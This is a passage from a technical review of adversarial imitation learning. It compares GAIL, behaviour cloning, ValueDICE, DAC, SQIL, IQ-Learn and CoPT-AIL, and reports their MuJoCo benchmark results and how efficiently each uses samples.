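The baselines for GAIL were behaviour cloning and two apprenticeship methods that match fixed features of the expert's behaviour, one based on Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and the other on Syed and Schapire's. Both apprenticeship methods used the same number of environment steps as GAIL. Every policy network had two layers of 100 units. Behaviour cloning trained on 70% of the expert's state-action pairs and stopped when its error on the other 30% stopped falling, so with four trajectories it learned from about 140 pairs.

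The table shows three of the tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%. The GAIL results for Reacher include a small entropy bonus, which helped with only four trajectories.

| Task | Expert trajectories | Cloning | GAIL | Environment steps for GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 80 | 13% | 107% | 75 million |
| | 160 | 37% | 106% | |
| | 240 | 59% | 108% | |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4% | 101% | 25 million |
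| | 11 | 19% | 96% | |
| | 18 | 63% | 106% | |
| | 25 | 84% | 108% | |
| Reacher | 4 | 82% | 28% | 10 million |
| | 11 | 95% | 94% | |
| | 18 | 98% | 96% | |

On Humanoid, behaviour cloning stayed below 60% of expert performance even with three times the data GAIL needed to match the expert. GAIL's small lead over the expert means little, because the expert's return varied by about 18% between episodes.

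HalfCheetah is the more informative case because its episodes always run for the full 1,000 steps, so GAIL can't have gained anything by prolonging them. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, an episode ends when the figure falls, so the survival bias described earlier could have helped GAIL, whose reward is always positive.

The two feature-matching baselines deserve more attention than they get. With four trajectories on Hopper, the method based on Abbeel and Ng's scored 3,572, the same as the expert, while GAIL scored 3,614 and behaviour cloning scored 51. Interaction and a few fixed features were therefore enough on that task, and the neural discriminator added almost nothing. The discriminator mattered on HalfCheetah, where the same baseline scored 734, and on Ant, where both baselines did worse than random actions. On Humanoid, both scored between about 5,100 and 5,400. The task gives 5 points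 per step for staying upright, or 5,000 for a full episode, so these policies had probably learned to stand and not much else.

On Reacher, by contrast, behaviour cloning did better than GAIL. With four trajectories the clone was already at 82%, while GAIL without the entropy bonus did worse than random. One likely reason is that an arm that overshoots can come back, whereas a figure that falls can't get up. Another may be that a standard Reacher episode lasts only 50 steps, so its 50-pair trajectories were probably complete recordings. The running tasks last up to 1,000 steps, and Ho and Ermon discarded most of each run.

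The scores are also noisy. For the five moving figures, each score comes from 50 episodes of a single trained policy. The cloned Walker scored 5,947 with 11 trajectories but only 1,264 with 18 and 1,599 with 25. This drop was probably due to luck in training rather than the extra data. A difference as large and consistent as the one on Humanoid would probably persist across more training runs, but many of the smaller differences might not.

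Ho and Ermon (2016) trained GAIL for 1.5 million environment steps on each classic task and 25 million on each of HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant. Later papers often give a much lower figure. In *Rethinking ValueDICE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) report that GAIL needs 3 million steps on MuJoCo locomotion, about an eighth of the 2016 figure for HalfCheetah. Part of the difference may be that the 2016 figures cover the full length of training, and a policy could have matched its expert well before the end. However, *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) cites a report that imitation methods can need more than 20 million steps on HalfCheetah. The lower figure seems reasonable for later implementations, but not for the original experiment.

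### Testing whether the expert's states matter

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether adversarial imitation outperforms behaviour cloning because it matches the states the expert visits or because of the divergence it minimises. Matching states would matter if the reward depended mostly on them. The choice of divergence would matter if, with little data, concentrating on part of the expert's behaviour were safer than covering all of it.

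Ghasemipour and colleagues' Walker scores, given earlier, favoured the explanation based on states. The same pattern was starker on HalfCheetah, where cloning scored −62, 641 and 872 with 4, 16 and 32 trajectories, while AIRL scored 8,043, 8,132 and 8,347. FAIRL, which uses the same divergence as cloning, was within about 150 points of AIRL at each trajectory count. DAgger scored 8,418. They left the explanation based on divergences open, since testing it would require experts with several distinct ways of doing a task.

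Ghasemipour and colleagues' cloning scores look oddly low next to those from 2016, however. On Ant, their clone scored 147 with 32 trajectories, about 2% of DAgger's 6,978, whereas Ho and Ermon's had reached 77% of its expert's performance with 25. Both groups thinned their demonstrations, but their experts differed. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained theirs with soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer off-policy algorithm whose policies may be harder to copy. The gap shows how much a cloning baseline depends on its set-up, so an adversarial method's lead over cloning in one paper is a poor guide to its lead in another.

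### ValueDICE and matching without interaction

GAIL requires interaction with the environment because its objective contains an average over the learner's own state-action pairs. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2019) introduces ValueDICE, a method that removes this average algebraically.

It starts from the reverse KL divergence, for which a standard identity gives

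−KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = min over x of { log Σ ρ_E(s,a) exp(x(s,a)) − Σ ρ_π(s,a) x(s,a) }.

Here x can be any function of a state-action pair. The best choice is log(ρ_π/ρ_E), the AIRL reward with its sign reversed. The second sum still calls for samples from the learner, so this form is no cheaper than GAIL. The useful step is to write x in terms of another function, ν:

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the learner would take there. Along one of the learner's episodes, the discounted sum of x is on average

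(ν₀ − γν₁) + γ(ν₁ − γν₂) + γ²(ν₂ − γν₃) + …,

where ν₀ is the value of ν at the first step, ν₁ at the next, and so on. Every term cancels except ν₀. The objective becomes

log Σ ρ_E(s,a) exp(ν(s,a) − γ E[ν(s′,a′)]) − (1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)].

Training adjusts ν to make this small and the policy to make it large. The states s, s′ and s₀ come from the recordings. The policy affects the objective only through a′ and a₀, the actions its network outputs for recorded states. Training therefore needs no interaction with the environment, although the objective still measures the distance between two occupancy measures.

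ν works as a kind of Q-function. It predicts the discounted sum of log(ρ_π/ρ_E) from a given pair onwards, and the policy learns to prefer actions that keep this sum low. ValueDICE therefore needs neither a separate discriminator nor a separate reinforcement learning algorithm. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that earlier off-policy versions of GAIL, which train the discriminator on stored episodes, come with no guarantee of matching the expert.

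In the ValueDICE experiments, the method outperformed behaviour cloning when both learned from a single expert trajectory without environment interaction. When it could interact, ValueDICE needed fewer environment steps than Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), the off-policy method that introduced absorbing states. It seemed to need as few demonstrations as GAIL and, like behaviour cloning, no environment interaction.

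### Why ValueDICE beat cloning

ValueDICE's advantage over cloning was puzzling because, in the worst case, no offline method can do much better than cloning. Li and colleagues note that the tasks used to establish this limit resemble MuJoCo locomotion, where an agent cannot recover from a fall. They first reproduced ValueDICE's advantage, then looked for its source.

They explain that the derivation of ValueDICE assumes ρ_E is known, but in practice a finite set of recordings stands in for it. Without interaction, every term in the objective concerns the policy's choice in a recorded state, so nothing guides the policy in other states. Offline ValueDICE loses the main benefit of matching because it never visits unfamiliar postures, which is how GAIL learned to recover from them.

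Li and colleagues proved two versions of this, both for tabular problems.

- If γ = 0, the cloning solution is also a best solution of the ValueDICE objective. Suppose the policy gives some probability to an action that the expert did not take in a recorded state. Training can then raise ν at that pair without limit, which drives the objective down without limit. The policy can prevent this only by choosing the recorded action.
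- If there is one expert trajectory, a finite horizon, and a policy that must act uniformly at random in every state missing from the recording, the cloning solution is the only best solution for total-variation matching.

Li and colleagues' first proof does not cover ValueDICE's usual setting of γ = 0.99, and they say that extending it to that case is technically difficult. They conjecture that other adversarial methods also reduce to cloning offline. Their experiments support the connection, although ValueDICE with γ = 0 could still beat their plain clone. They tracked the cloning loss while ValueDICE trained and concluded that the two methods were closely related. This is consistent with the earlier two-step example, in which matching found the right action in a state nobody had demonstrated, because the learner in that example knew where each action led.

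If the two methods aim at the same policy, ValueDICE's higher scores must have another cause, which Li and colleagues found in the training curves. Cloning did well early on and then got worse as training continued, the usual sign of overfitting. They then added a small amount of weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared network weights and so favours smoother functions. With this change, cloning nearly matched the expert from one complete trajectory, as ValueDICE did.

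ValueDICE's code included orthogonal regularisation, a penalty on the network's weights borrowed from image generators, and the method performed poorly without it. The original comparison was therefore between a regularised method and an unregularised one.

The form of the cloned policy also mattered. Kostrikov and colleagues had their clone predict both an average action and a spread around it, using the same hidden layers for both. Li and colleagues found that this version performed very badly, so they used a clone that predicts a single action, trained with the squared-error loss. They say the original choice was meant to be fair, since ValueDICE's own policy was also random.

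When the trajectory was complete, ValueDICE's learning curves looked much the same with and without environment interaction. But it failed even with interaction when Li and colleagues gave it ten trajectories with only every 20th step kept, while DAC still worked. They attribute the failure to optimisation. DAC uses a target network, a slowly changing copy of the Q-function that steadies its learning, and ValueDICE has none. This explanation is plausible but not proved, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

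Two other groups found weaknesses in ValueDICE at about this time. In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) observe that its gradients are biased when training uses small batches, because the objective takes the logarithm of an average. They also argue that the cancellation behind the method relies on an assumption about the data that rarely holds in training. Tests in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* are consistent with this. On HalfCheetah, ValueDICE's success depended on which of four sets of demonstrations, from different sources, it received. Sun and colleagues report that their replacement, SoftDICE, recovers the expert's policy from one trajectory with no interaction. This is useful, but behaviour cloning with weight decay also comes close to the expert in that setting.

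### Why one complete recording can be enough

Li and colleagues attribute cloning's success with a single trajectory, despite compounding error, to two properties of the MuJoCo tasks. The dynamics are almost deterministic, so the same action in the same state almost always has the same result, and every episode starts from nearly the same posture.

If both conditions hold exactly and a clone has learned every recorded action, it starts in the first recorded state, takes the recorded action, reaches the second recorded state, and so on to the end of the episode. It never meets an unfamiliar state, so it makes no initial mistake that could compound. In the tabular version, cloning's gap is at most of order |S|H/N, which is one factor of H less than the general bound. The factor |S| appears only because episodes may start in different states.

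Abbeel and Ng ruled out replaying a recorded drive because the traffic is different every time. These benchmarks have no traffic, so a complete recording of a good run comes close to specifying the actions for the whole task.

The tabular argument doesn't strictly apply to a walker, because a cloned policy gets every motor force slightly wrong. For the clone to succeed, the gait must also damp small deviations instead of amplifying them. The good results with weight decay suggest that the experts' gaits in that study do this, but an expert with a faster or less stable gait could be harder to clone.

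Subsampling expert demonstrations harms behaviour cloning much more than adversarial imitation learning. If a 1,000-step run keeps every 20th step, the cloned policy has a recorded action for the first state but none for the next 19, so it has to infer those actions from similar recorded states. An adversarial method relies on an estimate of how often the expert is in different kinds of state, and successive steps are so alike that one in 20 gives nearly the same estimate as the full run.

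In the 2016 experiment, the learners received about 200 state-action pairs from four HalfCheetah runs, which would contain 4,000 if complete. Someone who has recorded an expert has no reason to discard 95% of the recording. The result therefore shows only that GAIL copes much better than behaviour cloning with sparse snapshots of the expert, which is a real strength where recordings have gaps. Li and colleagues did not rerun the 2016 experiment with its original experts and networks, so it is uncertain how much of GAIL's lead would remain with complete trajectories.

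Subsampling also makes results harder to compare across papers. Twenty subsampled trajectories can contain the same number of state-action pairs as one complete trajectory, but they come from 20 separate runs and usually cover more of the state space.

### How a comparison reversed its conclusion

*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2021) made this last point about coverage, and its revisions show how unstable such comparisons can be. The first version's main advice was to consider non-adversarial methods. In the published version (Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank, 2024), GAIL performed well with every amount of data tested, and cloning was a strong baseline when data was plentiful.

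The published comparison covers behaviour cloning and six methods that interact with the environment. Each of the six ran for a million environment steps, with SAC as the reinforcement learning algorithm. The demonstrations were complete trajectories from D4RL, a public data collection. The table gives the returns for cloning and GAIL, averaged over the middle half of ten training runs.

| Task | Cloning, 5 trajectories | Cloning, 10 | Cloning, 25 | GAIL, 5 | GAIL, 10 | GAIL, 25 |
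|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 588 | 2,179 | 4,698 | 5,439 | 5,368 | 5,558 |
| HalfCheetah | 52 | 184 | 5,551 | 11,239 | 11,571 | 11,392 |
| Hopper | 701 | 1,139 | 3,272 | 3,518 | 3,581 | 3,468 |
| Walker2D | 909 | 4,688 | 4,956 | 5,110 | 5,042 | 5,056 |

Five demonstrations were enough for GAIL, so extra ones added almost nothing. With 25 trajectories, behaviour cloning came within 2% of GAIL's score on Walker2D and within 6% on Hopper, but reached only half of GAIL's score on HalfCheetah.

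An early version of the code used on-policy versions of some older methods, while the published version used SAC, which reuses old data, to train every method that interacts with the environment. GAIL also had many options, including three reward functions and several discriminator losses and regularisers. The large study by Orsini and colleagues had meanwhile shown which settings were worth trying. The published version also gave every method absorbing states and the same tuning budget of 30 trials for each number of trajectories. These changes were made together, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which of them changed the conclusion. But they all concern implementation and tuning, so the earlier advice probably didn't reflect a basic weakness of adversarial imitation.

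The same caution applies to other methods in the published version. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank could not get off-policy versions of three of the six methods to work, although the on-policy versions had worked in their earlier code. Low scores for those three reflect the conversion to off-policy learning more than the ideas behind the methods.

Imitation methods that interact with the environment can come close to GAIL without a discriminator network. PWIL uses a fixed formula to reward the learner according to how close its state-action pairs are to the expert's. With five trajectories, it scored 10,776 on HalfCheetah and 3,530 on Hopper, close to GAIL on both, but it was well behind on Ant and Walker2D. AdRIL, which also has no discriminator network, was close to GAIL on all four tasks with 25 trajectories. On HalfCheetah with five trajectories, PWIL and GAIL both scored over 10,000,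 while behaviour cloning scored 52. PWIL and GAIL both interact with the environment, and adversarial training is only one way to use that interaction.

These cloning scores are hard to reconcile with those of Li and colleagues. Both groups used complete trajectories of nearly deterministic tasks, but Li and colleagues brought cloning close to the expert with a single trajectory, while Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's clone scored only 184 on HalfCheetah with ten. One possible reason is that their clone shared its architecture with the SAC policy, which normally predicts both an average action and a spread, an arrangement Li and colleagues found harmful. The two studies also used different experts. In addition, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank chose one group of settings for all four tasks based on its result on the worst of them, which can leave a method poorly tuned for any particular task.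 Missing weight decay is probably not the reason, since they trained every method with AdamW, an optimiser that includes it, though the amount may have been wrong for cloning. Varying these factors one at a time could settle the matter. For now, the claim that cloning needs only one complete trajectory holds for some experts and implementations, and it would be unwise to rely on it for a new task.

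### What a benchmark score measures

The reported interaction also leaves out the steps spent on tuning. In the published comparison, each of GAIL's 30 trials involved all four tasks. If every trial ran for the full million steps, tuning took about 120 million steps for each number of trajectories, compared with 4 million for one final run on each task. The trials were also scored by the true return, which a real imitation learner doesn't have. Cloning's tuning used the true return as well, but scoring a cloned policy takes only a few test episodes. Someone applying GAIL to a new task might be able to use published settings, but couldn't check whether they worked by measuring the true return.

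Locomotion tasks also lack several of the difficulties described in the theory. Li and colleagues cite an argument by Jonathan Spencer and colleagues that the learner in these benchmarks can always represent the expert's policy, which removes one of the main reasons for cloning to fail. The experts in all the experiments above were themselves trained policies, without the hesitation or inconsistency of a person. And when dynamics are deterministic and there are few starting states, a learner hardly needs to know how to recover, which is the skill that interaction teaches best.

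Li and colleagues recommend benchmarks with random transitions and varied starting states. Swamy and colleagues went some way towards this by adding random actions in their tests of FILTER. A fair test of whether interaction is worthwhile would combine such randomness with complete demonstrations and a behaviour-cloning baseline tuned as carefully as the adversarial method. It would also count the environment steps used for tuning.

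## Experiments that reduce environment interaction

GAIL's high step count in 2016 came largely from using each batch of steps for a single update and then discarding it. Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, put this first among three causes of GAIL's inefficiency. The second is the small policy updates that adversarial training needs to stay stable. The third is that a Gaussian policy sometimes picks a force beyond the motor's limit. The simulator clips the force, and the policy gets no gradient to learn the limit from.

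### Reusing old steps

An off-policy method keeps its steps in a replay buffer, each as a record of the state s, the action a and the next state s′. To train the Q-function, it draws random steps from the buffer and moves Q(s,a) towards

r(s,a) + γ Q(s′,a′),

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′. Old steps remain valid for this purpose, because the result of taking action a in state s doesn't depend on which policy chose the action. The reward does go out of date, since the discriminator keeps changing.

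Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) applies this idea to GAIL. Kostrikov and colleagues used the off-policy algorithm TD3 and recomputed the reward with the latest discriminator each time they drew a step from the buffer. After each episode, DAC updates each network about once for every step in the episode, whereas the 2016 version of GAIL made one update per 50,000 steps.

The main tests used MuJoCo tasks with four expert trajectories each, subsampled to every 20th step. GAIL with TRPO needed up to 25 million environment steps to converge. Replacing TRPO with PPO, a later on-policy algorithm, cut this to about 10 million on one task. DAC reached similar scores with about a tenth of GAIL's interaction on average, and within the first million steps it outperformed GAIL on every task. Kostrikov and colleagues add that cloning is competitive with GAIL when the trajectories are complete. Their experiment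 is therefore good evidence that DAC needs less environment interaction than GAIL, but it doesn't establish that the tasks required interaction at all.

The DAC experiments also used recordings of people steering a simulated robot arm in virtual reality to reach a block or push it next to another. With 600 complete human demonstrations, training with the reward −log(1−D) and no absorbing states failed entirely, while DAC learned the task quickly.

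Blondé and Kalousis (2019), in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, independently developed a similar method, SAM. They compared it with GAIL on two pendulum-balancing tasks, Reacher, Hopper and Walker, varying the number of demonstrations for each task. SAM needed 10 to 100 times fewer environment steps than GAIL to reach the expert's level, which GAIL sometimes never reached. SAM usually took longer to train in wall-clock time, because it replaces new steps with extra computation on old ones.

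SAM used the reward −log(1−D) without absorbing states, so survival bias may have raised its scores on Hopper and Walker. To measure how large this effect can be, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair on Hopper. The policy still scored about 1,000, a third of the expert's return and more than cloning achieved. However, the bias doesn't explain SAM's lead over GAIL, since both used the same discriminator code.

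Blondé and Kalousis also tried adjusting the policy according to how a small change in the action would change the discriminator's output, which can be computed directly because the discriminator is a neural network. Adding this signal made SAM perform worse, because it reflects only the immediate reward, whereas the Q-function also includes later ones.

### Why a biased discriminator still works

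In theory, GAIL's discriminator should compare the expert with the current policy, but a replay buffer holds steps from all the policies so far, which makes the reward wrong. Suppose the expert and the current policy both have a density of 0.3 at some state-action pair, and the early policies never visited it. If half of the buffer came from the early policies and half from the current one, the buffer's density at the pair is 0.15. The ideal discriminator then gives D = 0.3/0.45, or two thirds, and the reward is 1.10 instead of the correct 0.69 for a perfect match. The policy will therefore visit the pair more often than it should.

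An exact correction weights each old sample by the current policy's density divided by the buffer's, a ratio of 2 in this example. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because the densities are hard to estimate and the weights can make the updates very noisy. They found that DAC worked well without them.

One reason is that the bias shrinks as the policy stabilises. When samples from the early policies make up only 10% of the buffer, the reward in the example is 0.75, close to the correct value. Old samples may also help by keeping the discriminator trained on mistakes that the policy could otherwise repeat. The analysis of OPT-AIL, described earlier, also gives the practice some theoretical support.

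Experiments support training the discriminator on old steps as well as new ones. Orsini and colleagues got their best results when the discriminator drew the learner's samples from the largest possible buffer. Blondé and Kalousis trained SAM's discriminator on both old and new steps, and saw none of the harm that replay had reportedly done to image generators. But prioritised replay, which draws steps with large prediction errors more often, prevented SAM from learning reliably. Blondé and Kalousis suspect that it kept selecting steps to which the discriminator had wrongly given a high reward.

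### Imitation through the Q-function alone

ValueDICE showed that a kind of Q-function can replace the discriminator, and two other methods reach the same end by different routes. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, gave every expert step a reward of 1 and every step of the learner's a reward of 0. These rewards never change. Each training batch contains equal numbers of both kinds of step, and training reduces the square of

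Q(s,a) − [r + γ log Σ exp Q(s′,a′)],

with the sum running over the actions a′ available in s′. The logarithm of the sum is a soft maximum, close to the highest Q-value when one action is much better than the others. The policy picks each action with a probability proportional to exp Q(s,a).

The learner gets no reward for its own steps, but it still learns to return to the expert's states. Suppose a car has left the track. One action leads back to a demonstrated state with a soft value of 10, and another leads further away, to one with a soft value of 1. With γ = 0.99, the actions' Q-values are 9.9 and 0.99, so the policy steers back with a probability above 0.999.

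The mixed batches in SQIL act as an implicit discriminator. At a state-action pair where the expert's density is 0.3 and the buffer's is 0.1, three quarters of the samples carry a reward of 1. Training on squared error fits the average, so the effective reward is 0.75, the same as an ideal discriminator's output. When the learner matches the expert, the effective reward falls to 0.5. Reddy and colleagues noticed this decay and found it harmless if training stops once the Q-function's error has converged.

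Reddy and colleagues also derived SQIL from behaviour cloning. Cloning an expert with a policy of this form means raising Q for the recorded action relative to the other actions in the same state, which leaves Q arbitrary in all other states. They added a penalty on the size of the rewards that Q implies, computed on both the expert's steps and the learner's. The resulting gradient is proportional to SQIL's, apart from one term for the value of the first state. The penalty links each state to the next, so high values spread from demonstrated states to the states that lead to them, along steps collected through interaction.

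SQIL outperformed behaviour cloning and was competitive with GAIL on four image-based games and on Lunar Lander, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. In one racing test, the car started its training episodes at right angles to the track, a position absent from the demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and stress its simplicity more than any reduction in environment steps.

*IQ-Learn* (2021), by Divyansh Garg and colleagues, starts from inverse reinforcement learning. It turns a Q-function into a reward with

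r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the soft value of the next state. If Q(s,a) is 5 and the next state is worth 4.5 on average, the reward is about 0.55 for γ = 0.99. For a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so a search over rewards can become a search over Q-functions.

Substituting this formula into the objective of inverse reinforcement learning simplifies it. Along the learner's episode, the intermediate values cancel, and its return plus the entropy bonus reduces to V(s₀), the soft value of the first state. What remains is

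Σ ρ_E(s,a) [Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]] − (1−γ) E[V(s₀)] − ψ(r).

Training adjusts Q to make this large, and Q determines the policy. A single network therefore represents both the reward and the policy, which avoids the adversarial training of two networks that destabilises GAIL. Sen and Bhatnagar pursue the same aim with a pair of Q-networks and a replay buffer, and report that their method needs fewer steps to match the expert.

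### Learning a model of the environment

A learner with a model of the dynamics can try out actions inside the model, which takes only computing time. In theory, MB-AIL keeps a set of plausible models. Li and colleagues suggest approximating this set by training several neural networks to predict the next state. They tested a practical version on three MuJoCo tasks, with 64 expert trajectories per task and three training runs.

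| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, MB-AIL reached about the same final score as OPT-AIL in roughly a third of the steps. On Humanoid, MB-AIL came within 2% of the expert's return, but OPT-AIL stopped improving at about a third of it, so their step counts are not comparable.

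The baseline results may understate how well GAIL and cloning can perform. Ho and Ermon's GAIL matched its expert on Humanoid after 75 million steps, so a much shorter run may explain GAIL's 1,614 here. Cloning reached only 58% of the expert's return on Walker2d, although Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's clone had come close to GAIL on that task with 25 complete trajectories. These doubts apply more to MB-AIL's lead over GAIL and cloning than to its step counts.

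### Half a million training runs

Each method above changed several things at once, and its developers compared it with a few other methods under settings they chose. Orsini and colleagues put more than 50 design choices into one program and varied them together, training over 500,000 agents. They first trained more than 120,000 agents with randomly drawn settings. They then dropped the clearly bad options and trained at least 250,000 more agents, from which they drew most of their conclusions.

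The ten tasks were five MuJoCo locomotion tasks and five with a simulated five-fingered hand. The hand turned a pen to a target angle, opened a door or hammered in a nail. The door and hammer tasks each came in two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained policy and one with demonstrations from people. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every 20th step kept.

Orsini and colleagues tested each agent ten times during training and averaged the scores, which approximates the area under its learning curve. Agents that learn quickly score higher on this measure, so it suits a study of how much environment interaction agents need, but it would undervalue a method that starts slowly and finishes best. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile across agents, which is roughly the score one could expect from the best of 13 random settings.

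Off-policy learning had one of the clearest effects. PPO needed far more environment steps than the three off-policy algorithms, which performed about equally well. This supports the explanation that DAC and SAM are fast because they reuse data, regardless of which off-policy algorithm they use. On most tasks, never deleting anything from the replay buffer worked best.

Rescaling each component of the observation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 often changed the score more than the choice of reward or algorithm, raising it on some tasks and lowering it on others. A larger Q-network helped, but the size of the policy network made little difference. The best discriminators had a single hidden layer.

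Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply each layer can respond to its input, was the best discriminator regulariser overall. Dropout, weight decay and the gradient penalty used in DAC came close behind. An earlier paper by Blondé, Paul Strasser and Kalousis had concluded that off-policy adversarial imitation needs a gradient penalty, but Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on all of that paper's tasks without any explicit regulariser. They point out that the earlier comparison used a single group of settings. In their own results, an unregularised discriminator works well only with a very low learning rate, so a comparison at one ordinary rate would make regularisation look essential.

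The best reward function depended on absorbing states and on whether the demonstrations came from a trained expert or a human. With absorbing states and a trained expert, −log(1−D) performed worse than other rewards on Humanoid and the pen task. Human data needed more regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates, which suggests that a discriminator easily overfits to a person's quirks.

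On the door task with human data, the discriminator even worked better when it did not use the demonstrators' actions. The demonstrators could stop when they thought the task was done, whereas the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the learner therefore had to make similar movements at a different speed, which required different actions. They conclude that methods tuned on demonstrations from trained agents may perform poorly on human demonstrations, and nearly all the savings described in this section were obtained with trained agents' demonstrations.

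### Starting from a cloned policy

Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020) found in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* that GAIL usually did worse after pretraining with behaviour cloning than from scratch. Ho and Ermon had expected this pretraining, which requires no environment interaction, to speed up learning, but reported no results for it.

They also tested an alternative in which the policy minimises both losses at once:

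α × cloning loss + (1−α) × GAIL's policy loss.

The weight α starts near 1 and halves every ten rounds, so it is about 0.03 after 50 rounds and the method turns into ordinary GAIL.

| Task | Random | Cloning | GAIL | Cloning, then GAIL | Joint loss | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −327 | 2,967 | 2,733 | 1,238 | 3,942 | 4,067 |
| HalfCheetah | −923 | −389 | 4,547 | 3,808 | 4,558 | 4,501 |
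| Hopper | 15 | 1,776 | 3,036 | 14 | 3,554 | 3,593 |
| Reacher | −137 | −87 | −10 | −10 | −8 | −4 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 789 | 6,718 | 712 | 6,800 | 6,513 |
| Car Racing | −75 | 695 | 420 | 595 | 733 | 740 |

On Hopper, GAIL training made a mediocre cloned policy no better than random actions. Policies trained with the joint loss performed close to the expert on every task and learned faster than with GAIL. On Car Racing, with image inputs and 20 demonstrations, the joint loss needed at most a tenth as many steps as GAIL. But cloning alone had already reached 94% of the expert's score there. The joint loss improved on that by less than the variation between runs, so its main benefit on this task was to prevent GAIL from making the cloned policy worse.

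Jena and colleagues attribute the failure of pretraining to a general weakness of pretrained networks, which sometimes generalise worse than networks trained from scratch. That could explain a modest loss, but hardly the collapse on Hopper. Orsini and colleagues also saw cloned policies deteriorate at the start of training. They give a more direct explanation, that the first updates rely on a discriminator and a Q-function with random weights. Pretraining helped very little overall on most of their tasks.

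The discriminator can't be the full explanation, because Jena and colleagues had trained theirs to distinguish the expert from the cloned policy before GAIL began. But their policy shared its hidden layers with the value network. An untrained value network would have sent large errors through those layers, which may have erased what they had learned from cloning. The cloning term in the joint loss keeps pulling the policy back towards the expert's actions while the other networks learn.

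A further test by Jena and colleagues fits this explanation. They fixed α at 0.5 and never trained the discriminator, so GAIL's part of the loss carried no useful information. The policy still outperformed behaviour cloning alone and learned faster than GAIL. They suggest that the meaningless rewards made the policy's actions more random in unfamiliar states, where a policy trained only by behaviour cloning might confidently take the wrong action.

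### Pretraining the reward as well

The 2026 paper on co-pretraining by Xu and colleagues explains mathematically why a good initial policy isn't enough. Like the analysis of OPT-AIL, it splits the imitation gap into reward error and policy error. Cloning reduces the policy error at the start, because the first policy is already close to the expert's. But the first reward is still random, and it may rank the expert and the clone quite differently from the true reward. The first updates then make the policy worse.

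A good first reward seems out of reach, since many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Xu and colleagues show that the learner doesn't need the true one. Suppose that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model. Then

log π_E(a|s) = r(s,a) − V(s) + E[V(s′)],

where r is the true reward and V is the expert's soft value. When one adds this up over an episode, the values of all the intermediate states cancel, leaving the true return minus the value of the first state. Every policy starts from the same distribution of states, so the last term is the same for all of them. The difference in return between any two policies is therefore identical under log π_E and under the true reward.

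Xu and colleagues' method, CoPT-AIL, runs behaviour cloning once to get both the initial policy and the initial reward, then continues with adversarial training. The cloned policy is an estimate of the expert policy π_E, so its log-probabilities can serve as the initial reward. This reward is the cloning loss with the sign reversed, but reinforcement learning sums it over the states that the learner itself visits.

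Their theorem covers tabular tasks with a maximum reward of 1 per step. After K rounds with N demonstrations, the contribution of the initial reward to the gap is at most of order

C·S·A·H²/(K·N),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. C is the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the clone visits a state and how often the expert does. The total bound beats an earlier one for training without pretraining once N exceeds about C·√(S·A·H²/K). For 100 states, four actions, 100 steps and 10,000 rounds, that is 20C demonstrations.

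C could be very large in exactly the tasks where cloning fails. If the expert falls in one episode in 1,000 and the clone in half of them, C is at least about 500, and the threshold rises to 10,000 demonstrations. In states that the expert rarely visits, the clone's log-probabilities are weak evidence of what the expert would do. The theorem also assumes that the learner can compute the exact Q-function in every round. K therefore counts rounds of optimisation, not environment steps, and the analysis leaves out the effect of an untrained Q-function, which Orsini and colleagues also blamed.

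Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated bodies, with 10 or 20 demonstrations per task and three training runs. It learned at least as fast as the rival methods on all eight tasks. On four of them, including two with a one-legged hopper, it came close to the expert's performance in far fewer steps than the rivals. They report these results as learning curves, without step counts.

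The comparison between CoPT-AIL and its rivals is not quite even, because CoPT-AIL's policy network had 1,024 units per layer and most of the others had 256. The same difference in width had a large effect on MB-AIL's score on a simulated walker. A comparison between versions of CoPT-AIL is more convincing. Pretraining only the policy left learning speed about the same and made learning unstable on two tasks. Pretraining both the policy and the reward made learning faster and more stable, most visibly when a simulated walker had to stand or walk.

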